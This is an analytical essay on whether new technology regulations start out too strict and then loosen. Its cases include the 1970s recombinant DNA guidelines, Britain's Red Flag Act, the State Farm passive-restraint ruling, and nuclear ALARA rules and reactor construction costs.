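# Do new technology regulations overshoot and then relax?

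## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Technology regulation is the law and official practice that governs how people may develop, sell and use a technology. It includes aircraft licences, clinical trials for new medicines, price limits on telephone calls and court judgments against the makers of faulty lifts. Lawmakers write much of it while the technology is young, when they face the Collingridge dilemma, named after the historian of science David Collingridge. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* summarises it, the dilemma is that nobody at first knows enough about the harms to control them well, and by the time people do, control has become hard.

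According to a common account, governments alarmed by an unfamiliar technology impose strict rules, then relax them as experience shows the danger to be smaller than people feared. Some people conclude that a legislature facing a new technology should discount its own alarm, on the grounds that early rules are reliably too strict.

The account combines three claims: that the first rules are too strict, that they later loosen, and that they loosen because experience shows the danger to be smaller than people thought. Each can be true without the others, and writers who seem to hold all three often don't. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes a cycle that runs from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which new technologies "provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation". Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the legislation is excessive but doesn't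 later loosen. In his view, it entrenches the firms already in the market and goes out of date because agencies find their own rules too laborious to amend. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, describe a rise and fall in public fear rather than in regulation. They say that policymakers did little to restrict the printing press, the phonograph or the cinema, so the cycle they describe can occur without any rules being made.

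### What counts as strict, and as too strict

Stringency is how much a rule demands of those it binds, in cost, delay or forbidden activity, and how firmly officials enforce it. Relaxation is any fall in stringency. Repeal is its most visible form, but a legislature can also delay a rule, exempt some firms, narrow the rule's scope, or cut the inspectors' budget without changing the statute. Counting only repeals therefore misses much relaxation. It also misses some tightening, because a fixed numerical limit can become more restrictive as technology changes. Dickinson reports that many American states once barred anyone under eighteen from operating a lift that travelled faster than 200 feet a minute. As lifts got faster, the same rule covered more of them.

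A rule overshoots if it is stricter than its costs and benefits justify. The answer can depend on when one weighs them. A rule overshoots by foresight if it was too strict given what people knew when they adopted it, and by hindsight if it was too strict given what they learned afterwards. Critics of an old rule usually judge it by hindsight but present their conclusion as if it showed overshoot by foresight.

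Whether a regulation overshot also depends on whose costs are counted. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines overreaction as policy that imposes social costs, objective or perceived, without offsetting benefits, and treats it as both a fact and a matter of interpretation. Dickinson uses the Catholic Church's censorship of printed books as a leading case of legal overreaction. Yet the Church feared that printed heresy would break its authority, and across much of Europe it did. Modern readers call the censorship excessive because they do not count the loss of papal authority as a harm.

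Price and entry rules need to be distinguished from safety rules, because the two have had very different histories. Price and entry rules, which economists also call "economic regulation", settle who may sell and at what price. Safety rules aim to prevent injury, illness or other harm from a product or activity. Rose (2014), in *Learning from the Past*, reviews about thirty-five years in which governments dismantled price and entry controls in natural gas, trucking, stockbroking, retail banking and the airlines, and finds that they rarely deregulated where the concern was risk, product quality, health or the environment. Eisner (1994), in *Discovering Patterns in Regulatory History*, divides American regulation into four successive "regimes" and places the deregulatory statutes of the 1970s and 1980s in surface transport, airlines and finance. He adds that a new regime does not eliminate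 the earlier one, so the health and environmental rules of the preceding years stayed in place.

So a list of famous deregulations may be a list of price rules, which can be lifted for reasons unrelated to danger. Rose gives some credit for the reforms to economists, whose studies showed that regulation raised costs and often held back innovation. Governments learned that the rules were expensive, not that trucks were safer than people had feared.

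The other distinction is between prior approval, which requires a firm to get official permission before it sells or uses a product, and liability, which lets the firm go ahead but makes it pay if the product hurts someone. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four factors that determine which approach suits an activity: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. By these criteria, a heavy approval process is easier to defend when a product could do more damage than its maker could pay for. Economists disagree about how widely this argument applies. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that negligence liability alone is inefficient under uncertainty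 and that advance rules can correct the inefficiency. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios.

When a government replaces an approval requirement with liability, stringency probably falls, but not to zero. Gans (2024) cites work by Galasso and Luo in which patenting on medical implants dropped 35 percent after a potential extension of product liability. Approval requirements can also burden firms beyond the paperwork. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulating on the Technological Margin* argues that a firm can often adapt to an obsolete rule or work around it, but that a requirement to ask permission may be politically impossible to get past.

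### Why loosening does not prove an early mistake

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new technology is dangerous, in which case it will do 200 units of harm a year. A rule that costs 10 units a year would prevent all of it. The rule's expected saving is 0.10 × 200 = 20 units a year, twice its cost, so a sensible legislature adopts it. Some years later, better evidence cuts the probability to 1 percent. The expected saving falls to 0.01 × 200 = 2 units a year, 8 less than the rule costs, so it is now sensible for the legislature to repeal it.

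The decisions at both dates were reasonable given the evidence available at the time, so the rule overshot only in hindsight. More generally, a rule is worth having when *pH* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of danger, *H* is the harm and *C* is the rule's yearly cost. Here the break-even probability is 10/200, or 5 percent, and the evidence moved the estimate from above that to below it.

Extending the example shows a problem with testing the claim by counting repeals. Suppose research will eventually move the estimate from 10 percent to either 1 percent or 91 percent. If the initial estimate was well calibrated, the two outcomes must average 10 percent, so the estimate has to fall to 1 percent nine times in ten (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10). A government that adopts ten such rules for ten unrelated technologies, and judges every one correctly, should therefore expect to repeal about nine.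 A historian would find a relaxation rate of 90 percent, even though none of the rules was a mistake when it was adopted. Together, the ten rules cost 100 a year at the start and are expected to save 200, of which 182 comes from the one technology that ends up looking dangerous.

A low rate of real dangers across similar cases would suggest overshoot by foresight. If the rate was below the break-even point of one in twenty, the officials' 10 percent estimate was too high and their rules as a group cost more than they saved.

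Formal models give a similar result. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that can learn about a technology's risks over time, and find that the best path of adoption is gradual and convex, starting slowly and then speeding up. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyse a cap on how far a firm may scale up a technology in each period, which is adjusted as new evidence arrives. The firm cares less about the harms than society does, or stands to gain more from success, and it may know things the regulator doesn't. Among the policies that give society the best worst-case result, this adaptive cap is the only one a regulator would still want to follow later. Scaling up is irreversible in the model, so the cap can stay the same or rise but never fall. To an outsider, an ideal regulator in this model would look exactly like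 one who started too strict and then relented. The theorem covers only ideal regulators, so it doesn't establish whether any real one set the first cap sensibly.

Some regulators have planned for rules to loosen. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* describes how the Asilomar guidelines on gene splicing matched containment to estimated risk, with the expectation from the outset that scientists would re-examine the containment levels as they learned more.

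A strict rule can block the evidence that would justify relaxing it. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish learning by waiting, where understanding improves with time alone, from learning by doing, where only wider use reveals the effects. A ban still allows the first but prevents most of the second. The think tank AEI makes this complaint about the old red flag laws, which required someone to walk ahead of a motor vehicle with a warning flag. It argues that because the flagman gave the warning, people on the road had no need to learn how to behave around fast cars. In the example above, such a rule could hold the estimate at 10 percent for decades without anyone finding out that it was a mistake.

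### Four paths a rule can take

Strict-then-looser is one of several shapes that the history of a rule can have. Each of them rules something out.

| Path | What happens | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, then looser | Heavy early rules; stringency falls as evidence of danger weakens | Early rules were light, or strict rules long outlast the evidence for them |
| Ever stricter (a ratchet) | Each alarm adds to the rules, and stringency does not return to its earlier level | Stringency drops back to where it stood before the alarm and stays there |
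| Late and weak | Binding rules arrive long after good evidence of harm, and demand little | Demanding rules take effect before good evidence of harm, or soon after it |
| Back and forth | Stringency rises and falls repeatedly | Decades of movement in one direction |

Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, explains how the late-and-weak path could come about. American agencies need a lot of information before they can lawfully issue a rule, so they delay while a technology's effects are uncertain. Meanwhile the young industry consolidates and gains political allies, so it can oppose a rule much more strongly by the time the agency could justify one. His examples are fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles. If he is right, governments do least in the early, uncertain period, which is close to the opposite of overshooting.

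Between 1984 and 1996, the US Congress deregulated cable television prices, re-regulated them and deregulated them again, as Rose describes. How such a case is classified can depend on the period studied, since the first change alone would count as relaxation and the second alone as the ratchet.

The table cannot show whether rules loosened because officials learned more about the danger or because industry pressed them, since both would produce the same trend. Telling them apart requires knowing the order of events. If officials were responding to what they learned, evidence of lower danger should come before the change, and rules should hold or tighten where the evidence got worse. If they were responding to industry pressure, rules should loosen whether the evidence improved or got worse, and the timing should track elections, lobbying and the industry's growth.

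### The selection problem and the prevention problem

Most of the cases people cite in this debate are famous because they were extreme. The red flag laws are the usual example. According to AEI, Britain repealed its law in 1896, and Vermont passed one in 1894 and dropped it two years later. People rarely cite moderately strict rules that turned out about right, because they make poor anecdotes.

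Conclusions about overshoot depend as much on the choice of field as on the choice of case. Grady and Castro take their past panics from printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures, which lacked the physical dangers of chemicals or aircraft, so it isn't surprising that the fears faded. Someone who starts with harms that governments were slow to notice will reach conclusions like those in the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which urges governments to respond to ignorance as well as risk and to fund long-term research into early warnings. Both collections may describe each case accurately, but neither can be used to estimate how often overshoot happens.

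A dispute over transatlantic regulation shows how much hand-picked examples can distort the picture. The political scientist David Vogel argued that the United States had the stricter risk rules until about 1990 and Europe has had them since; an essay in The Regulatory Review sets out that claim with examples such as pesticides, car emissions and new drugs. To test it, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, pooled 403 published lists of risks, reduced the entries to 2,878 distinct risks, drew 100 at random, and scored the relative stringency of European and American rules on each one for every year from 1970 to 2004. They found some evidence of a modest shift towards European precaution after about 1990, but the most common trend was no change. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013)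 reports that only 5 percent of the sample showed the full reversal, so Vogel's examples were real but unrepresentative.

Their sampling method is more useful for studying overshoot than their results are. They scored Europe relative to America, so the score would have stayed flat if both had started too strict and relaxed at the same rate.

Random sampling doesn't solve the prevention problem, because a danger that never appeared may have been prevented by the rule. Dickinson, for example, counts the early lift laws as an overreaction to a machine that now has a decades-long safety record. But lifts built up that record under laws that dealt with ropes, brakes, safety clutches and automatic doors. The laws may have been redundant, because Elisha Otis had already demonstrated his safety brake in New York in 1854 and builders would have fitted it anyway, or they may have forced careless landlords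 to fit it. We would expect a good safety record in either case, so the record can't show whether the laws were needed.

In the worked example, if the rule prevents all the harm, a year without harm is certain whether or not the technology is dangerous. Neither one such year nor forty should therefore change the 10 percent estimate. The rule's defenders also cannot cite those years as proof that the rule worked.

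Only evidence that the rule did not affect can change the estimate: laboratory tests, accidents where compliance was poor, the record after a repeal, or the experience of places that never had the rule. Sometimes the law itself provides a comparison. In 1901 Minnesota required licensed lift attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Comparing accidents per ride above and below that threshold, with some allowance for the taller buildings in big cities, would better show whether the licence did any good than a century of safe lifts does.

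## The case that rules start strict and loosen with experience

The fullest version of this claim combines the work of several writers, because most of those who explain why rules start strict say less about why they loosen.

Dickinson makes the broadest argument that rules start out strict. He argues that legislators who act early are "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". The risks of a new technology are easy to picture immediately, but its benefits arrive slowly and go to people who haven't organised to ask for them. One of his examples is American comic books, which the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed for delinquency and violence in a 1954 book. A Senate subcommittee held hearings that year. Hoping to avoid legislation, the publishers adopted a code that restricted what they printed for decades, and Congress never had to pass a law.

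Grady and Castro, who write for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, also describe how fear of a new technology fades. In their "tech panic cycle", fear is low at first because only specialists know the technology. Then critics, threatened industries and newspapers amplify one another's warnings, and politicians repeat them in speeches and bills. Fear fades once people use the technology and the predicted harms don't come, and eventually the critics move on to something newer. Their clearest example is Herbert Samuel, who as British Home Secretary in 1916 blamed films for much of the rise in juvenile crime. In 1932, as Home Secretary again, he told Parliament that the cinema on the whole prevented more crime than it caused.

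British film censorship fits the pattern less well. Grady and Castro write that the British Board of Film Censors began in 1913 with two rules, against nudity and against showing Christ, and had seven by 1926. Censorship tightened for more than a decade while the public was getting used to films. The relaxation they describe came much later and applied to a 1980s law on home videos.

Grady and Castro advise legislators to hold off on laws aimed at generative AI until the panic about it has passed. But justified alarms also begin with critics and newspapers, and while an alarm is under way, officials can't tell from its intensity whether it is justified. They also concede that society and markets often adapted to reduce the risks people had worried about, so some of the fears that faded may have been useful.

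### How a whole public can be wrong together

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how many people can misjudge the same danger at once. Their explanation starts with the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. When many people talk about a danger, examples come to mind more easily, the danger seems likelier, and more people talk about it. People who know little about a risk also take other people's alarm as evidence, which is often sensible. People who privately doubt the alarm tend to keep quiet because they don't want to seem callous.

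A small example, which isn't theirs, shows how reasonable people can reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the residents near an old waste dump think it equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each then gets a private hint that is right two times in three. They speak in turn, and each follows the balance of the evidence so far, including their own hint, or just their own hint if the evidence is tied. The dump is in fact harmless, but the first two residents get wrong hints and call it dangerous. The third has a hint that it is safe. Two hints against one make the odds two to one in favour of danger, so she calls it dangerous too, and so should everyone after her. The statements of a hundred alarmed residents then carry no more information than those of the first two. The chance that the first two are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine.

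By the same arithmetic, if the dump is dangerous, there is a one in nine chance that the first two residents call it safe and everybody follows. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can hide risks as well as inflate them, and that some have drawn attention to long-neglected problems. They think this unevenness helps explain why American safety rules differ so much in value for money. Rules on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 per life saved, while some rules on carcinogens cost well over $10 million. These figures suggest that regulators misdirect a lot of effort, but not that they overshoot in general.

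In the cascade account, public alarm pushes politicians into overreacting. Maor (2021), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that political executives sometimes overreact intentionally, largely when they are vulnerable to voters. Better data wouldn't necessarily reverse such a rule, since its sponsor may never have thought it proportionate, though a safer seat might lead the sponsor to reverse it.

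Together, these arguments form a sequence. A vivid incident or image makes a technology frightening before it has much of a record, so officials have no data to reassure the public. They risk little by restricting it, because it has few users and no trade association, and the rule mostly prevents products that nobody has seen. People use the technology anyway, under the rule or in another country, and a safety record builds up. Use also creates customers who resent the restriction and firms that can afford lobbyists. By then, a politician who wants to loosen the rule can cite the safety record and expect votes from the customers and money from the firms.

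This case depends largely on whether early restriction is easy. It isn't easy for the slow-moving American agencies that Wansley describes, but a legislature or a funding body can restrict a young technology on suspicion.

Kuran and Sunstein also don't expect loosening to happen by itself. Once a policy rests on a settled belief, both can persist even after the original evidence is found to be wrong, because anyone who speaks up becomes unpopular and is unlikely to change much alone. Their example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside an old chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York. By their account, people still feared it two decades after scientists had found its alleged health hazards essentially unfounded. But a consensus that depends on silence is fragile, and a small shock can bring hidden doubts into the open. Their theory therefore suggests that rules will go unchanged for long periods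 and then shift abruptly, rather than ease steadily with experience.

### Gene splicing, 1974 to 1982

The best example supporting the claim is the American rules on recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues spliced bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer. A year later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier method. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the episode, scientists began calling Berg for materials for alarming experiments, and when he asked them about safety, he found they had not thought about it at all.

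In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that might create toxic, cancer-causing or antibiotic-resistant organisms. Laboratories around the world stopped these experiments, although nobody had been hurt. In February 1975 more than 140 scientists from 16 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to start again. They were close to stalemate until the last evening, when lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable if someone fell ill. The next morning nearly all the scientists accepted the organisers' plan, which sorted experiments into four tiers by estimated hazard, with stricter precautions for each higher tier.

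On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued detailed guidelines based on the plan. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, ordinary good practice at an open bench, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks where researchers worked through gloves built into closed cabinets. They also set three levels of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the middle level, EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive in nature. Cloning random pieces of mouse DNA required both P3 and EK2. The NIH banned some experiments, including cloning the genes for potent toxins, using DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, and releasing altered organisms into the environment.

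The rules did start strict, because of an alarm raised by the specialists, who had the most to lose from a restriction. The public took it up afterwards. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor invoked Frankenstein at city council hearings on Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, and the council then imposed a three-month moratorium. Distillations counts 16 bills in Congress by 1978, none of which passed. One would have punished violations with prison and fines of up to $50,000, and another would have given control of the research to a national commission with a majority of non-scientists.

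The public alarm mattered mainly because it delayed the loosening. Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few experts on infection, who would have known that E. coli K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. But the guidelines stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

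The NIH had promised to revise the rules frequently but had set no procedure for doing so. Its advisory committee began a new draft in January 1977, held a workshop on the bacteria that June, and presented a complete rewrite in September. A public hearing followed in December. After that came meetings on viruses and plant diseases, a review by the health secretary's staff, a second round of public comment and another hearing. Environmental law also required a formal impact statement, which took until October 1977. The new rules took effect on 2 January 1979.

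Opponents of the research also went to court. One suit tried and failed to stop an NIH experiment designed to measure the disputed danger. The experimenters put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into E. coli and exposed mice to the bacteria. Their results, published in 1979, showed no sign of infection in the mice that had swallowed the bacteria. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson complains that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The rules didn't stop researchers from studying the risks altogether, because the tiers let the milder experiments go ahead. By February 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies with no indication of harm.

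The 1979 revision exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others, and set out a procedure for further changes, including abolition of the rules. In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. LeRoy Walters, a Georgetown ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that by about 1982 the committee had essentially completed its original task, and local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight. Distillations reports that the guidelines became voluntary in 1981, but Walters, the better witness on this point, writes that Fredrickson and the committee's chairman rejected a proposal to make them voluntary and relaxed them further instead.

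This looks a good deal like learning. The workshop and the 250 studies came before the loosening, and Walters notes that other industrialised countries seem to have relaxed their rules at roughly the same time, as one would expect if their regulators were all reading the same results. But pressure from the people being regulated was also growing. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, and Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, doubled in value on its first day of trading in October 1980.

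In hindsight, the 1976 guidelines overshot. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, was calling the affair "hopelessly overblown" as early as 1977, and by the start of 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, was complaining that the NIH wasn't relaxing the guidelines fast enough. Walters doubts that they were too strict given what people knew at the time, because nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and infectious microbes and tumour viruses were already known to endanger laboratory workers. Fredrickson agrees. He thought that Congress and the activists had overreacted, but that scientists facing the same uncertainty again should be just as cautious.

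Walters estimates that the research lost "2 or 3 years at the most". He doesn't show how he reached that figure, and as a long-serving member of the committee he isn't a neutral judge of its work. He thinks the main fault of the guidelines from 1976 to 1978 may have been the lack of "a clearly articulated process for their timely revision", more than their strictness. Without such a process, any proposal to change the guidelines could look like an attempt to break them. The timing supports him, since one revision took two years and later ones came quickly once a procedure existed. But evidence of safety was accumulating over the same period, which could also explain the faster revisions. Britain had also chosen minimal rules that officials developed case by case, so if the missing procedure had been the main cause of delay, one would expect the British to have loosened their rules well before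 the Americans. Walters's remark about parallel relaxation is too vague to show whether they did.

The failure of the bills probably mattered as much to the loosening as any procedure, because an agency can rewrite its guidelines but only Congress can rewrite a federal statute. Cambridge, however, put the NIH rules into local law and still requires a city permit for recombinant DNA work. The loosening also did not cover every use of the technique. In the mid-1980s, the same NIH committee began reviewing experiments that put altered genes into patients, case by case. After Jesse Gelsinger, a patient in one of these experiments, died in 1999, Fredrickson expected stricter rules for all research on people.

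### The man with the red flag

The favourite example is Britain's much older Locomotives Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act. It required a crew of three for any self-propelled road vehicle, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. People usually tell the story as if it began there and ended with repeal in 1896, but the full sequence was more complicated.

| Year | What changed | Direction |
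|---|---|---|
| 1861 | Speed limits of 10 mph in the country and 5 mph in towns | First national limits |
| 1865 | Limits of 4 mph and 2 mph; the walker with the flag | Tighter |
| 1878 | No national requirement for the flag; the walker could be 20 yards ahead | Looser |
| 1896 | No walker for vehicles under three tons, which could now go at 14 mph | Looser |
| 1903 | A 20 mph limit, but also number plates, driving licences and an offence of reckless driving | Both |
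| 1930 | No speed limit for cars, but compulsory insurance | Both |
| 1935 | A 30 mph limit in built-up areas; a test for new drivers | Tighter |

Parliament had set looser limits four years before the Red Flag Act, so the Act wasn't an opening overreaction. Members had reason to worry about traction engines, some of which weighed 12 to 14 tons and travelled on roads full of horses, and they could point to people the engines had already killed. The railways and the horse-drawn carriage trade, which stood to lose business, also lobbied for tight limits. A few members objected at the time that 2 mph was unreasonably slow, which is some evidence that the Act overshot even by what people knew then.

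The burden of the rule changed most before 1896. Having someone walk in front was a nuisance for a 14-ton engine that was never going to move fast, but it made a one-ton motor car useless. Critics often blame the Act for a thirty-year delay that handed the industry to France and Germany, but Karl Benz patented his car only in 1886, so the Act can have held back the petrol car in Britain for only about ten years. The thirty-year figure may be fair for steam carriages. In the inequality *pH* > *C*, the burden *C* rose sharply while the danger stayed much as people had thought. Parliament's response in 1896 fits that reading, since it freed the light vehicles and left the heavy engines, its original concern, under the older and slower rules.

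The danger turned out to be far greater than anyone had feared in 1865. Great Britain recorded 4,886 road deaths in 1926, the first year of the official count, and 7,305 in 1930, under a 20 mph limit that most drivers ignored. Parliament still abolished the limit for cars from the start of 1931. The usual argument was that keeping a limit so routinely broken brought the law into contempt. If officials had been responding to evidence of danger, they would have kept the limit or enforced it.

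After abolition, deaths fell to 6,691 in 1931, then climbed to 7,343 in 1934, about one for every 330 motor vehicles in the country. In 1935, when the 30 mph limit came in, they dropped by 11 percent to 6,502. Driving tests and new pedestrian crossings arrived at about the same time, so the limit can't safely be credited with the whole drop. Nor can abolition be safely credited with the fall in 1931, when the slump may have held traffic down. Still, the return of a limit in towns after four years of rising concern looks like a tightening of the rules in response to experience.

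A defender of the claim can fairly answer that 7,000 deaths a year don't justify making a man with a flag walk ahead of cars. People valued cars enough to accept those deaths, and a walking pace would have been the wrong rule even for a machine that dangerous. This is a good argument that the Act was too strict for cars, but anyone who makes it concedes that the rule loosened because its burden had become intolerable, rather than because people had learned that the danger was small.

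### Cases chosen because they fit

Writers cite gene splicing because the feared organisms never appeared and the rules really were loosened. If the altered bacteria had made a few laboratory workers seriously ill, the same guidelines would be a standard example of foresight. Writers still cite the Red Flag Act because it is funny. Two cases selected this way can show that strict rules sometimes loosen, and the first is decent evidence that they can do so because of what people learn. Estimating how often this happens would require something like a count of alarms that did and didn't prove false.

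The best reply is that selection also works in the other direction. Dickinson, following the policy analyst Adam Thierer, argues that one harm of precaution is that some possibilities are never discovered. Cars and gene splicing were valuable enough to outlast their early rules, and carmakers in France and Germany helped by showing the British what was possible. A technology that a strict rule killed outright would have no users, safety record or lobby, and no historian would think to list it. The famous cases may therefore omit the worst overshoots, as would even a random sample of known technologies. Comparing places with and without a rule might reveal some, but those rules would have started strict and stayed strict. They would support Dickinson's complaint about early lawmaking but count against the idea that the mistakes correct themselves.

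## The case that rules tighten and do not loosen

People who see regulation as a ratchet agree that governments often overshoot, but they think rules tighten after each alarm and then stay tight for decades, whether or not the alarm was justified. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives American nuclear power as an example. In 1973 the federal government expected nuclear plants to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. According to the paper, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much to build.

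### Why a rule might stick

An accident is a single event with victims, and it usually leads to an inquiry that recommends new rules. Nothing comparable prompts anyone to remove a rule, since a year without accidents isn't news. Officials also expect more blame for an accident they allowed than for a useful product they delayed.

Firms that have complied with a rule may come to like it. Suppose a safety rule forces every manufacturer to spend $50 million on a test laboratory. They all oppose it at first. Once they have built the laboratories, repeal wouldn't refund the money, but it would let new competitors enter the market without spending it. Dickinson's complaint that early laws entrench existing firms relies on this logic, and the NRC seems to accept some of it. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes changes to its rules on nuclear materials* lists several 2026 proposals meant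 to reduce "anticompetitive barriers" in the licensing of radioactive materials. But the logic applies only to one-time costs. Established firms should defend rules that impose those costs on new entrants, but they would still gain from repealing a rule that costs them money every year.

American law also makes rules hard to repeal. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to phase in "passive restraints", which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts, and the department estimated that the devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981, with the car industry in trouble, the department's road safety agency cancelled the requirement before it took effect. The agency had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99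 percent, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. The agency concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might protect hardly anyone.

Insurers sued. The carmakers argued that a court should treat a repeal as leniently as an agency's decision not to make a rule. Justice White (1983) rejected that argument for the Supreme Court in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*. An agency that repeals a rule, like one that adopts it, must examine the evidence and explain how it leads to the decision. White wrote that any legal presumption is "against changes in current policy that are not justified by the rulemaking record". The agency failed the test, partly because it had never considered requiring airbags alone. The government then restored the requirement, phasing it in over four years from September 1986, according to a later Justice Department brief.

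The decision protects whatever rule is already in force, strict or lax, so it doesn't by itself make rules tighten. But an agency that adopts a rule in a panic has to work harder to repeal it than it would have worked to avoid adopting it. White also conceded that repealing a rule may be easier to justify than adopting a new one, since repeal may cost less. And the history of the restraint rule looks more like back and forth than one-way tightening. In about 60 official notices, the government imposed the requirement, amended it, rescinded it, imposed it again and rescinded it again before the case reached the Supreme Court.

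### As low as reasonably achievable

Nuclear power is the ratchet view's main example, and critics of its regulation blame the "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) standard above all. American rules limit a radiation worker's dose to 5 rem a year and a member of the public's to 0.1 rem, about ten times the dose from a chest X-ray. Since 1971, regulators have also told plants to reduce doses below those limits as far as is reasonably achievable. The standard relies on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. Under this model, every further reduction lowers the risk, so a plant can stop only when further reductions are no longer reasonably achievable.

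Regulators can decide what is reasonable by putting a price on exposure. Suppose they value each rem avoided at $5,000. A $20,000 shield that cuts the workers' combined dose by 10 rem costs $2,000 per rem, so the plant should buy it. A second $20,000 shield that cuts the dose by only 2 rem more costs $10,000 per rem, so the plant should not buy it.

Critics say regulators asked instead whether the plant could afford the second shield. Jack Devanney makes this charge in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, which Crawford (2021) summarises on his blog, *The Roots of Progress*. On this view, regulators treat precautions as reasonable as long as nuclear power costs roughly as much as its competitors. If coal power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and nuclear power costs 6, regulators can require another 2 cents of precautions. If an engineer then cuts nuclear costs by a cent, regulators can require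 one more cent of precautions, and customers never see the saving. Devanney adds that because "the regulatory ratchet only works one way", nuclear costs rose along with coal's in the 1970s but didn't fall when coal became cheaper after 1980.

Officially, ALARA never required plants to take every possible measure, only reasonable ones, as the NRC explained in 2021 when it refused petitions to drop the standard. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises the NRC as too lax, makes the same point in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott 2026). But in July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish ALARA, and conceded that people had often applied such standards "without a reasonable stopping point". It also noted that firms generally spend much more to avoid a given dose than the official valuation of that dose would justify.

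If ALARA really absorbed every cost saving, abolishing it should save the industry a lot of money. The NRC expects the change to save industry about $9.53 million a year. American reactors generate nearly 800 million megawatt-hours a year, so even if they got all of that money, they would save about a cent per megawatt-hour. Amir Bahadori, a radiation safety specialist at Kansas State University, calls the savings "quite small" in Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026), and thinks that workers who felt less safe might demand enough extra pay to cancel them out. Devanney could reply that existing plants are already built, and that the gains would come from new ones. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, also expects the change to matter more for new, smaller reactors. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that this standard, rather than nuclear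 regulation as a whole, made nuclear power too expensive to compete.

### What happened to the cost of a reactor

Builders of nuclear plants in the 1960s worked under fairly informal quality checks. In the 1970s regulators wrote increasingly specific standards for steps such as placing concrete and testing reinforcing steel, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at construction sites. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Trevor Klee, in an essay on how an accident might halt AI, writes that nobody died and that illness nearby did not clearly increase. The NRC nevertheless required builders to document their compliance in much more detail. By Klee's account, the government authorised no new reactor construction between 1979 and 2012.

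Costs had been climbing since well before the accident. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, looked at 107 American plants and found that the cost of building a unit of capacity rose about 2.15-fold each time the industry's total capacity doubled. Forecasters usually assume that costs fall as builders gain experience. Costs rose within all four of the standard designs they examined, so a shift towards more elaborate reactors doesn't explain the increase. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Plants begun after 1970 cost on average 241 percent more than planned, before interest. Construction could also take decades. Builders started the second reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee in 1973 and finished it in 2016.

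To find out why, Eash-Gates and colleagues first broke down the increase in the cost of a whole plant between 1976 and 1987, with the reactor design unchanged. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. This category includes much of the cost of regulation as well as the cost of bad management. The explanation given in the federal database that supplied the figures is a mixture of new safety rules, designs that kept changing in response, work redone by crews, and low morale.

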